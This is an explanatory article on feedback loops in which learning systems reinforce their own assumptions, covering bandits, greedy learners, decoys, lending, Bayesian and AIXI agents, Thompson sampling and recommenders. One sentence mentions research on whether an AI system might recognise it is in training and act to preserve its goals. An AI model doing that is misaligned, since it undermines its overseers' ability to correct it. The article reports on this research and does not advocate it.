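# Feedback loops in which a learning system reinforces its own assumptions and rewards

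## How a learning system comes to choose its own evidence

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples and results, rather than following rules written out in full by a programmer. Many such systems keep learning after their release, and much of their new data records what followed their own decisions. This can create a self-reinforcing loop, in which a system's choices shape the data or rewards it learns from in ways that strengthen its existing model, whether or not that model is right. Researchers have described such loops in video and shopping recommendations, lending, policing, hospital care and the training of language models.

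A hypothetical video service with a single subscriber illustrates the mechanism. The subscriber would watch six of every ten documentaries shown on her home screen. Because she is new, the service estimates her tastes from those of other people of her age and city, and predicts that she would watch one in ten documentaries and four in ten comedies. It fills the ten places on her home screen with the titles it estimates she is most likely to watch.

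In the first round, the service fills all ten places with comedies and she watches four, which matches its estimate for comedies. The log contains nothing about documentaries, so the service doesn't change that estimate, and the second round looks like the first. After the third, the service has thirty observations about comedies and an estimate that fits them well. Its estimate for documentaries is as wrong as it was on the first day, and the company has no data that contradicts it.

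The problem gets worse if the service counts a missing view as a refusal. Suppose the catalogue has ten documentaries and the original estimate carries the weight of ten past observations, one of them a view. Each round then adds ten refusals. Over three rounds, the estimate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, then 1 in 30, then 1 in 40, although the service has not shown her a documentary in any of them. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) explains that when the records show no interaction between a user and an item, the user may have had no interest in it or may never have seen it. To tell the two apart, the service needs a record of exposure, meaning which items it showed to which users.

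### The basic terms

The model here is the set of estimates. In a real service, it is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in facts about a user and a title and outputs a probability. The training data are the records a learning procedure uses to set those numbers. The reward is a number that measures how well a decision turned out, in this example 1 for a title watched and 0 for a title ignored. The policy is the rule, often probabilistic, that the system uses to choose what to do in each situation.

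In supervised learning, the learner receives examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions without being told which are right and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, distinguish the two by who controls the data. Classical statistical learning starts from a dataset that the learner had no part in collecting. A doctor who chooses treatments, by contrast, sees the effects of the treatments prescribed but never how the same patients would have responded to the others. This feedback is selective because the doctor learns the outcome only of the chosen option. Foster and Rakhlin call it partial or bandit feedback.

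The bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard version, in which an agent is in a room with several gambling machines. The agent does not know what each machine pays on average, and with each pull it sees the payout of only the machine it chose. This is the simplest form of reinforcement learning because the agent's actions do not change the room. In the general problem, an action can also change the situation in which the agent must choose next.

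Each pull earns a reward and provides information. Similarly, *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) notes that each recommendation is an opportunity to observe the user and so affects how good later ones can be. Exploitation means choosing the option that now looks best, while exploration means choosing an option for the information it may provide. A greedy learner always takes the option its current estimates rank highest and never explores on purpose. Foster and Rakhlin show that it can settle permanently on an inferior option, and they attribute this failure to selective feedback rather than to making decisions in sequence. If the video service learned every evening how the subscriber would have responded to every title in the catalogue, a greedy policy would soon show her documentaries.

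A feedback loop can raise a system's confidence without raising its accuracy. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right on 79 per cent of the questions. They were more overconfident on harder questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they gave themselves a 34.2 per cent chance of success, but the true figure from life tables was 9.6 per cent.

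This kind of check needs answers from outside the system. *Position* (2026) notes that a language model cannot compute whether its own sampled answers are correct and has to rely on an external source of ground truth. For comedies, the video service has such a source in what the subscriber watches, but it has none for documentaries. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the viewing log would find it perfectly calibrated, because it forecast four views in ten and got four. Its error about documentaries is a blind spot, an error that the data generated by the system's own behaviour does not reveal.

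### The cycle and its points of entry

Each round of learning has four steps. The system chooses an action under its current policy, observes what follows, scores the observation with a label or a reward, and updates its model, which then governs the next choice. A feedback loop can enter at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one.

At the first step, as in the documentary case, the system's choice determines which data it will see. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), which studies the recommendation feed of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, distinguishes items the model has never scored for a user from items it has scored but never shown. Some items in the second group have high scores. A screen has room for only a few items, so an item may go unshown whether its score is high or low, and the score then goes untested.

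In the second step, the world responds to the system's choices. A subscriber who sees nothing but comedies for a year may come to prefer them or may cancel. Either way, the later data differ from what they would have been under another policy. If the subscriber comes to prefer comedies, the data also agree with the system's original estimate.

The scoring step can go wrong in its labels or in its rewards. Labels are wrong when a log records documentaries the viewer never saw as ones the viewer refused. Developers create a similar problem when they train a language model on its own text as if it were fresh evidence. Rewards can mislead when a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own earlier answers, with no outside check, or when the learner can influence how the reward is set up. For example, if the video service learns what counts as a good evening from a satisfaction survey, and also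 decides when to send the survey, it can get higher ratings by sending it after comedies.

In the last step, a person or an automatic procedure decides which changes to keep. The company might try twenty versions of its model for a week each and adopt the one with the highest score. Part of that score is luck, so the winner will probably do worse afterwards. If the company instead compares the versions on old logs, a version that would have recommended documentaries gets no credit for them, because the logs contain no documentary views.

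### A classification of feedback loops

Research on fairness in automated decisions about people has classified the places where a decision can feed back. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the decision system as a chain. A person with real characteristics comes forward from the population, the system measures some of that person's features, a model makes a prediction, a decision follows, and in time there is an outcome. The decision can act back on any of the earlier parts, and each of these possibilities is one of five types of loop. The five types cover all the examples in the 27 papers reviewed.

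| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Speech recognition works less well for non-native speakers, who stop using it, and later training data come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | The news articles that a system selects shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measured characteristics only | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score goes up |
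| ML (machine learning) model | Which cases enter the training or validation data | A lender learns about repayment only from applicants who received a loan |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, which makes default more likely |

Several types can operate at once. Lending can show all five, depending on what a decision in fact causes.

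To compare the types of loop, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users and one video. Each user has an interest in the video between 0 and 1. The system predicts from past clicks whether the user will click, shows the video if the prediction exceeds one half, and retrains after every round. In most runs, one group has an average interest of 0.7 and the other 0.3. In the sampling loop, users who were not shown the video left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current share of users. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at about that size. In the individual loop, the recommendations changed users' interests, and the two groups drifted towards opposite extremes. The outcome loop raised or lowered the chance of a click by 20 per cent, and the predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' real interest.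 The simulation's rules for how users respond are assumptions, so the runs show what each loop can do but not how often real platforms behave this way.

The ML model loop is the general form of the documentary case and the most closely related to self-reinforcement. The sampling loop has a similar effect, but its data are missing because people have left. Individual and outcome loops matter where a system's influence on people makes its predictions come true. The feature loop matters less, although a recommender that treats viewing time as a sign of interest is partly measuring what it chose to offer. Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial versions, in which people respond strategically to a decision rule, for instance by opening several credit lines to appear more creditworthy. These fall outside the subject because they involve outsiders gaming the system.

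The classification's definition of the ML model loop is broad enough to include a model trained on its own outputs, but the examples all concern records of people. The classification also has no separate category for rewards that a model computes from its own answers, for luck in the selection of changes, or for a learner that can influence its own reward function.

### Neighbouring problems

A predictive policing system registers crime only where officers go, so a feedback loop begins when its predictions direct patrols and the new arrests are added to its training data. A biased dataset alone does not create this loop. If a city's old arrest records reflect where the police used to patrol, a model trained on them will inherit the distortion, but the distortion has a fixed size and a better dataset would remove it. Under a test from Pagan and colleagues, there is no ML model loop if each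 new case enters the training data regardless of the decision, however often the developers retrain.

Ordinary change in the world can also make a model wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes shifts with outside causes, such as the ageing of a hospital's population, from shifts caused by the model's own use, as when a triage system alters which patients arrive. Only the second kind is part of a feedback loop. It includes performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. The two kinds can look alike in the data, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what would have happened under different decisions.

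A system can reinforce its own errors without trying to protect its model. The video service has no such goal, and its error persists because of how it collects data. The system does not plan this reinforcement, and usually its builders do not either. Researchers separately study whether an AI system might recognise that it is in training and act to preserve its goals.

Some feedback corrects errors. Engineers call feedback positive, or reinforcing, when it amplifies an effect and negative, or balancing, when it damps one. Pagan and colleagues warn that other fields use "positive" and "negative" to mean good and bad results, and they prefer to ask whether the whole system settles in a desirable state. Damping does not guarantee accuracy. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a warning that a patient will soon return to hospital prompts follow-up care that prevents the return. A model retrained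 on those records could wrongly rate such patients as low-risk.

A system can correct an error only if the error leads it to collect evidence that contradicts it. Suppose the video service had made the opposite mistake and estimated that a subscriber would watch six in ten documentaries when she actually watches one in ten. Documentaries fill her first screen, and she watches one. With the same weights as before, the estimate drops to 7 in 20, or 35 per cent. That is below the 40 per cent for comedies, so the service shows her comedies in the second round. A policy that follows the highest estimate therefore tests its overestimates but not its underestimates.

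Two further runs of the simulation by Pagan and colleagues show the same contrast. In the feature run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, but it kept receiving accurate new information about everyone, and its error was close to zero after 50,000 steps. In the ML model run, the system began with the same prediction for all users and gained a new record only when it showed the video. Its error soon vanished for the keener group but lasted far longer for the other group. It disappeared there only because random noise occasionally pushed a few members over the threshold, so the system showed them the video.

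## Options that a system never tries

The video service in the opening example underrates documentaries and collects no data that would correct the error. The same thing can happen in any system that chooses whatever its model ranks highest and learns only about what it chooses. If such a system underrates an option and therefore ranks it below another, it does not choose that option. It then receives no evidence against its low estimate, so the estimate stays low.

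Each premise can fail. A system may depart from its own ranking because its designers built in exploration, because of chance (as in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues), or because the subscriber searches for a documentary by name.

A system may also learn about options it has not chosen. If people who like history dramas tend to like documentaries, and the model reflects this, each history drama the subscriber watches raises the estimate for documentaries too. How much one option reveals about another depends on the model's assumptions, and much of the theory of greedy learning is about those assumptions.

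An underestimate can last indefinitely only if it is below the true value of some worse option that the system can settle on. The service's estimate of 0.1 for documentaries meets this condition, because comedies are really worth 0.4. An estimate of 0.5 would not. If the service put comedies at 0.4, documentaries would rank first, and it would soon correct their estimate towards the true 0.6. If a lucky week had raised the estimate for comedies to 0.55, the service would show comedies until their average fell below 0.5, and then switch to documentaries.

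### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats what has worked drops the options that did badly at first, including those that were merely unlucky, so it never gathers the experience that would show the unlucky ones are better than they seemed. An option that did well by luck, by contrast, gets more trials, and its average comes down. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat down on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones as well.

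Denrell and March proposed that people and organisations can come to avoid risky and novel options because of the way they sample them, even without disliking risk. Slower or less precise learning can reduce this effect by giving rejected options more chances, but the learner then also takes longer to abandon options that really are bad.

The bias does not require complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studied a learner who merely samples a disappointing option less. The option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner takes k samples, then h more if their average is positive or l more if it is not, and finally averages everything. The expected final average is

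−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)],

which lies below the true mean whenever h is larger than l. With two samples at first, then ten or one, and σ equal to 1, it comes to −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end with an average below zero. If σ is 5, the expected average is −0.705, so the bias is worse for options with variable payoffs.

A bad start has more weight in the final average than a good one because fewer payoffs follow it. Suppose the first two payoffs average +1 and ten more follow with mean 0. The expected final average is then 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more payoff follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the expected average across both is negative.

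A learner who keeps sampling an option eventually loses the bias about it, but the bias remains if the learner gives up the option. Denrell gives online reviews as an example. If customers avoid products with poor reviews, and only buyers write reviews, a bad early average lasts longer than a good one.

### A greedy learner with two options

Suppose a learner has two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give nothing. The learner tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, breaking ties at random. The two trials have four possible results.

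| Better option pays | Worse option pays | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | Stays with the better option for good |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | Stays with the worse option for good |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | Picks at random until one option pays, then stays with it for good |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | May switch several times before settling |

The second row shows the simplest failure, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The better option now has an average of 0. The worse option has already succeeded once, so its average stays above 0 and the learner never returns to the better one. The learner then loses an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in reward per round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Multiplying by the probability of 0.15 gives an expected loss of about 300 from this row. The third row adds about 125, since the worse option is the first to succeed in five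 cases out of twelve.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. This learner's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With the best bandit algorithms, it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A greedy learner can still get stuck on the worse option when it starts with more than one sample of each. With ten samples each, the chance that the better option returns ten zeros is about six in a million. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that this figure greatly understates the risk, because the learner can fail in less extreme ways. The better option need only average less than the level at which the worse one settles. In the example, it yields a reward four times or fewer in ten trials with a probability of nearly 5 per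 cent. The learner is then stuck if the worse option's average happens to stay above the better option's.

Banihashem and colleagues modeled the problem as customers choosing between two products after reading all earlier reviews. Each customer estimates a product's value somewhere within a confidence interval around its average rating. A parameter η sets the width of the intervals, so that they contain the true value with probability at least 1 − e^(−2η). For any fixed η, almost all customers choose the worse product with positive probability. This probability falls exponentially as η grows, which is why the standard algorithm UCB1, which rates each option at the top of its interval, needs intervals that widen as the number of rounds increases. Pessimistic customers fail about as often as neutral ones, or more often. A small share of optimists helps a great deal, because everyone else can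 read their reviews.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes such failures, with some positive probability, as the typical case for bandits with several separate options. Experiments with language models show similar behaviour. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model chose which of two other agents should do a task in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 30 times. Every model they tested settled on one agent within the first few rounds and rarely switched, and in many runs that was the worse agent. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm mostly chose the better agent but still occasionally tried the other.

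Making a model's outputs more random doesn't necessarily improve its exploration. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that language models explored too little in two-option problems. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are, changed the models' surface behaviour but not their underlying strategy. Training on bandit problems can even make exploration worse. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), the trained models were more likely than the original model to abandon the best option for the rest of a 300-round episode.

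*VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in software design. A language model repeatedly rewrote the code around a fixed video-understanding model, with a record of how each version had scored. It continued with a mechanism 77 per cent of the time after an early win, but 8 per cent of the time after an early loss or tie. Because the scores were noisy, it dropped some useful mechanisms after a single unlucky test. Lin and colleagues added controlled experiments at the start of the search, which keep a mechanism under consideration until it has had enough tests.

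### Decoys and self-identifiability

The two-option learner treats its options as unrelated. Most real models treat them as related, so observing one option also gives information about others. For any finite set of possible reward functions, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determined exactly when this information keeps a greedy learner from getting stuck on a worse option, in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*.

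In this setting, a reward function gives the average reward of every option. The learner is given a class F of candidate functions that contains the true one, f*. In each round, it uses least squares to find the candidate that best fits all rewards so far, then takes the option that has the highest average reward under that candidate.

A decoy is an incorrect candidate reward function that correctly predicts the reward of the option it ranks best, even though another option is better. In symbols, f_dec is a decoy if its best option a_dec satisfies f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*), where f* is the true reward function and a* is the best option under f*. A learner that has adopted the decoy chooses a_dec, receives the predicted reward, and so gets no evidence that the decoy is wrong.

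An inferior option is self-identifiable if its true average reward is enough, given the class F, to show that it is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior options are, which means that it has no decoys.

In the earlier example, the two options are worth 0.7 and 0.5. If F also contains the function (0.3, 0.5), that function is a decoy because it ranks the second option first and gives that option's correct value. If F instead contains only functions whose two values add up to 1.2, no decoy exists. Once the learner finds that the second option is worth 0.5, it can infer that the first is worth 0.7 without trying it.

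Their central theorem shows that in a self-identifiable problem with K options, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t). Here T₀ is the number of initial samples, and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the true function and any other candidate on any option. The theorem also shows that if a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample per option, there is some positive probability that it chooses the decoy's option in every later round, so expected regret grows in proportion to time.

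The proof of the first half considers an inferior option that the learner keeps choosing. After enough trials, the option's average reward is within Γ/2 of its true value, and only candidates that give it exactly that true value can be the best fit. By self-identifiability, each of these candidates ranks the option below another, so the learner stops choosing it.

The second half combines two events. In the first, the initial sample of every option other than a_dec happens to land close to what the decoy predicts. In the second, the running average of a_dec stays close to its true value in all later rounds. If both occur, the decoy fits the data better than any other candidate in every round. The events are independent because they concern different options, and each has positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur.

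The guaranteed probability of failure can be extremely small, since its lower bound is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), with Γ now measured from the decoy. For two options and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 200. The theorem establishes that a greedy learner can fail forever, but it does not give a realistic estimate of how often. The positive half is also weaker support for greedy learning than it may seem, because in a self-identifiable problem any algorithm succeeds as long as it stops choosing an option once the data have shown it to be inferior.

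Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including problems where rewards are a linear function of an option's features. Suppose each option has two features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.25. The best option, (+1, +1), gives a reward of 0.75, while (+1, −1) gives 0.25. A model with weights 0.125 and −0.125 also predicts 0.25 for (+1, −1), and it ranks that option first. A learner with this model can keep choosing (+1, −1) forever without correcting the sign of the second weight.

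### When varied users replace exploration

A recommender usually has some information about each user before it chooses, which researchers call the context. The condition for a decoy is then stricter, because the decoy must predict rewards correctly in every context for the option it rates highest there. Slivkins and colleagues proved that no decoy exists for linear models if the feature vectors of each option vary in every dimension and independently of the other options. Whichever options the learner chooses, the contexts in which it chooses them then provide enough equations to determine all the weights.

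In the video service, this would work through other subscribers. The model might rank comedies first for one woman and documentaries first for a retired teacher. The teacher's viewing corrects weights that the model also uses for the woman, so its estimate of her interest in documentaries rises even though the service has never shown her one.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved a related result for two options, each with its own weights. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires contexts to vary in every direction within any group of people that a linear rule might assign to one option. If they do, a greedy learner's regret grows as slowly as that of the best algorithms, because ordinary variation among people provides the information that the learner would otherwise need to explore to get. They also cite a comparison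 by Bietti and colleagues (2018), in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

These results depend on both the variety of contexts and the model's assumptions. If the contexts are too uniform, decoys return even for linear models. If the model assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards, Slivkins and colleagues found that decoys are typical even with contexts, because the system can learn little about one user from very different users. Since a designer may not know which situation applies, Bastani and colleagues proposed Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts without exploration and begins to explore only if a test shows that its estimates are converging too slowly.

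### One-sided feedback in lending

A bank sees repayment only from the applicants it approved, so its feedback is one-sided. Defaults correct the model when it wrongly approves applicants, but the bank gets no data showing that a rejection was wrong. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano studied this problem in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020). It also occurs in hiring, spam filtering and decisions to release prisoners.

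The main negative result involves a small group whose features have nothing in common with anyone else's. One applicant in ten belongs to this group, and these applicants are actually slightly better than the bank's cutoff. The bank estimates the group's quality from loans it has already made to members, but because outcomes are noisy, the estimate may fall below the cutoff. If it does, the bank rejects everyone in the group, and its loans to other people provide no information about them.

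In a moderate example, the bank has 100 past loans to the group and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so its estimate of the group's value has a standard error of 0.1. If the true value is 0.1 above the cutoff, there is a 16 per cent chance that the estimate falls below the cutoff and the bank rejects the group. The expected loss grows with every round, even though the bank retrains continually and started with a proper random sample.

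This problem comes from a lack of context diversity. Real groups usually share some characteristics, so loans to one group provide some evidence about another. Jiang and colleagues expect the problem when two subgroups have few characteristics in common, and warn that minority groups may bear more of the errors.

Their remedy adds a bonus to each applicant's predicted value. The bonus is proportional to √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where x is the applicant's list of features and A is a matrix that summarises the features of everyone approved so far. The bonus is large for unusual applicants and shrinks as the bank approves more people like them. To bring the average loss per round down to ε, this method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a bank that trains once on an initial sample and never updates, the guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε³ rounds.

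Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets in which all the outcomes are known. They trained an initial model on 5 per cent of the cases and then revealed an outcome only when an algorithm accepted the case. On a German credit dataset, with a logistic model and half the cases below the cutoff, the total loss was 35.71 for the greedy method and 20.33 for theirs. On a bank marketing dataset with the same settings, the losses were almost equal, at 23.22 and 23.23. The researchers tuned a parameter in the exploring methods that greedy learning lacks, so the comparison somewhat favours the exploring methods.

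Crude exploration can be worse than none. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on spam filters in which a simple greedy filter did better than one that randomly accepted some messages it would otherwise have rejected, with a probability that declined over time.

### Why correct Bayesian updating is no cure

A Bayesian learner can stay wrong for a long time even though, unlike a greedy learner, it keeps track of its uncertainty. It assigns a probability to every hypothesis and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

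In Denrell's analysis, Bayesian learners who take more samples after a good start hold beliefs that are correct on average across all learners and all the options they might face. When payoffs and priors are normally distributed, however, more than half of the learners end up with a belief below the prior mean. The average is still correct because the minority above the prior mean are further from it.

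A Bayesian learner can also have good reason to stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a probability of one half that this step never comes. The agent weights each reward 10 per cent less than the one before. At the start, the uncertain action is worth trying because its expected value is 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe one.

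Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action again at step 100 and receives 0. The probability that the action will never yield a reward rises to 102/103. One more try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. If the uncertain action starts yielding rewards at step 150, the agent gets only half the available reward at each later step, even though it updated its beliefs and calculated expected value correctly.

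AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It assigns each one a prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, however bad, some prior makes AIXI follow it. They call such a prior dogmatic.

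The construction starts with an ordinary Bayesian mixture of environments, ξ, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let π be the policy that the agent is to follow. Leike and Hutter define a further environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent obeys π. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 for ever. The new prior combines them as

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number.

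Now suppose the agent has followed π through some history h. Both parts of the mixture assign this history the same probability, so ν(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is

½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε).

The history cancels out, so the probability that the agent gives the punishing environment does not depend on it. If ε is 0.1, that probability is 91 per cent after one step and after a million.

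Deviating from π earns no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.091 in the example. Following π is worth as much as it would be under ξ. As long as that value is above 0.1, the agent's only optimal action is the one that π prescribes. The agent deviates only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following π.

Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes. If they differ only in what they predict after the agent deviates from its policy, and it never deviates, the odds stay the same. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict correctly the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

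The theorem shows that correct updating is not sufficient on its own. It does not establish how common the priors it relies on are, and one objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter themselves describe their cases as unlucky or adversarial choices. A milder version of the problem can occur without such a prior. A person who is fairly sure that a mushroom is poisonous, and never eats it, will remain fairly sure.

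### Self-confirming equilibrium

This situation is an example of what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined it in 1993 as a state in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the player observes. Beliefs about situations that never arise may still be false.

For example, a firm stays out of a market because it expects the company already there to start a price war, when in fact that company would tolerate a competitor. The firm never enters, so it never sees the reaction that would correct its belief. The firm would do better to enter, so this is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others would actually do.

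A learner that has settled on a decoy is in the same kind of equilibrium, but with only one player. Its model is right about the option it takes and wrong about an option it does not take, and it chooses the best option according to that model. The equilibrium concept describes the states in which learning can settle. By the theorem on decoys, a greedy learner reaches such a state with positive probability and never leaves it.

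### Thompson sampling as a reply

The usual solution keeps Bayesian beliefs but changes how the learner acts on them. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the learner draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. The learner therefore keeps trying a promising but uncertain option, but less often as the evidence against it grows.

Suppose that in the two-option example, the better option has returned 0 and the worse one 1. A greedy learner never takes the better option again. A learner that uses Thompson sampling, and began by treating all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a one in six chance of taking it in the next round.

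*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to environments in which actions have lasting consequences. The learner draws an environment, follows the best policy for it long enough to cover almost all of the discounted future, and then draws again. It follows each policy for this long because some discoveries require a whole sequence of unusual actions.

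They proved that if the true environment is among the countably many that this learner considers, the expected gap between its future reward and the best possible future reward shrinks to zero. The true environment's posterior probability never falls to zero, so the learner keeps drawing it and gathering evidence about the best policy. If another environment wrongly implies that a different policy would earn more, the learner eventually draws that environment too, tests the policy and rejects it. A dogmatic belief that disobedience will be punished does not survive if some of the alternative environments call for disobedience, because the learner eventually draws one of them, disobeys and finds out whether the punishment is real.

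The guarantee does not specify a speed of convergence, and Leike and colleagues constructed a case in which the learner keeps making tests that lose reward infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. For example, a learner might have 1,001 options, of which one is known to give a reward of 0.99, one unknown option gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, always taking the known option earns 10 less than always taking the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 options on average before it finds the best one, and so earns about 500 less. Recommendation companies have run live tests to find out whether the gains from exploration outweigh the losses in practice.

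### When exploration is dangerous

These theorems also use a peculiar definition of optimality, which compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a trap where no action earns any reward therefore counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point this out, and add that an agent that is optimal in this sense must explore every trap in case it contains something valuable. To show that regret per round shrinks to zero, they had to assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

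Cohen and colleagues formalised this concern in a theorem about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal, in this limited sense, in every computable environment. If the real environment offers no way to obtain nearly maximal reward for ever, such an agent will with probability 1 be either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated means that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world this would be a great loss of ability, since people can hurt themselves with many ordinary objects.

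The proof depends on a result called the "try everything" lemma. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times. There is a computable environment that matches the real one up to that point, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. An agent with the guarantee cannot ignore this possibility, so it must keep trying every course of action for ever. If one of them carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and it falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

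Cohen and colleagues say the theorem covers Thompson sampling because it has a form of optimality that Leike and colleagues had not proved. The theorem applies to an agent that has unlimited time and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It no longer applies if designers know that certain actions are fatal and exclude them. The danger also depends on the task. A video service that tries a documentary risks wasting one place on a home screen, whereas a doctor who tries a treatment that looks inferior may do permanent harm.

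Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The agent normally takes the action it expects to be best, but it hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and earlier agents with optimality guarantees. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and if the mentor also avoids a good option, the agent may never learn that option's value.

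## Recommender systems that learn only from what they show

Large recommender systems choose among billions of items, far more options than in the bandit problems of the previous section. They never show a given user most of these items, and the items they do show provide most of the data for their next version.

### How a video enters the training data

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, fills its feed. When a user opens the app, a retrieval stage narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate by combining predictions of how long the user would watch it and whether she would like or share it. The platform sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the app. A typical feed contains about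 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform records these responses and uses them to update its models.

A video is left out of the training data if the retrieval stage doesn't select it or the ranking stage scores it too low to be shown. Researchers call the resulting distortion "exposure bias", and retraining tends to preserve it.

Exposure also affects what the responses that the platform does collect mean. People click more on items near the top of a list, so a click may reflect an item's position as well as the user's taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this mixture algorithmic confounding. They point out that it also distorts tests of new systems on old logs, favouring systems similar to the one that produced the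 log. For example, researchers often compare recommenders on the MovieLens datasets, which come from a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, a method that uses patterns in many people's past choices. Other collaborative filters are likely to do well on these datasets.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for exposure by giving more weight to responses that the old system was unlikely to collect. The propensity is the probability that the old system would show a particular item in a particular situation. Suppose an old policy μ, called the logging policy, has produced n records. The estimated average reward of a new policy π is

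V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ,

where xᵢ is the situation in record i, aᵢ is the item shown and rᵢ is the reward. If the new policy would show an item five times as often as the old one did, each record of that item counts five times.

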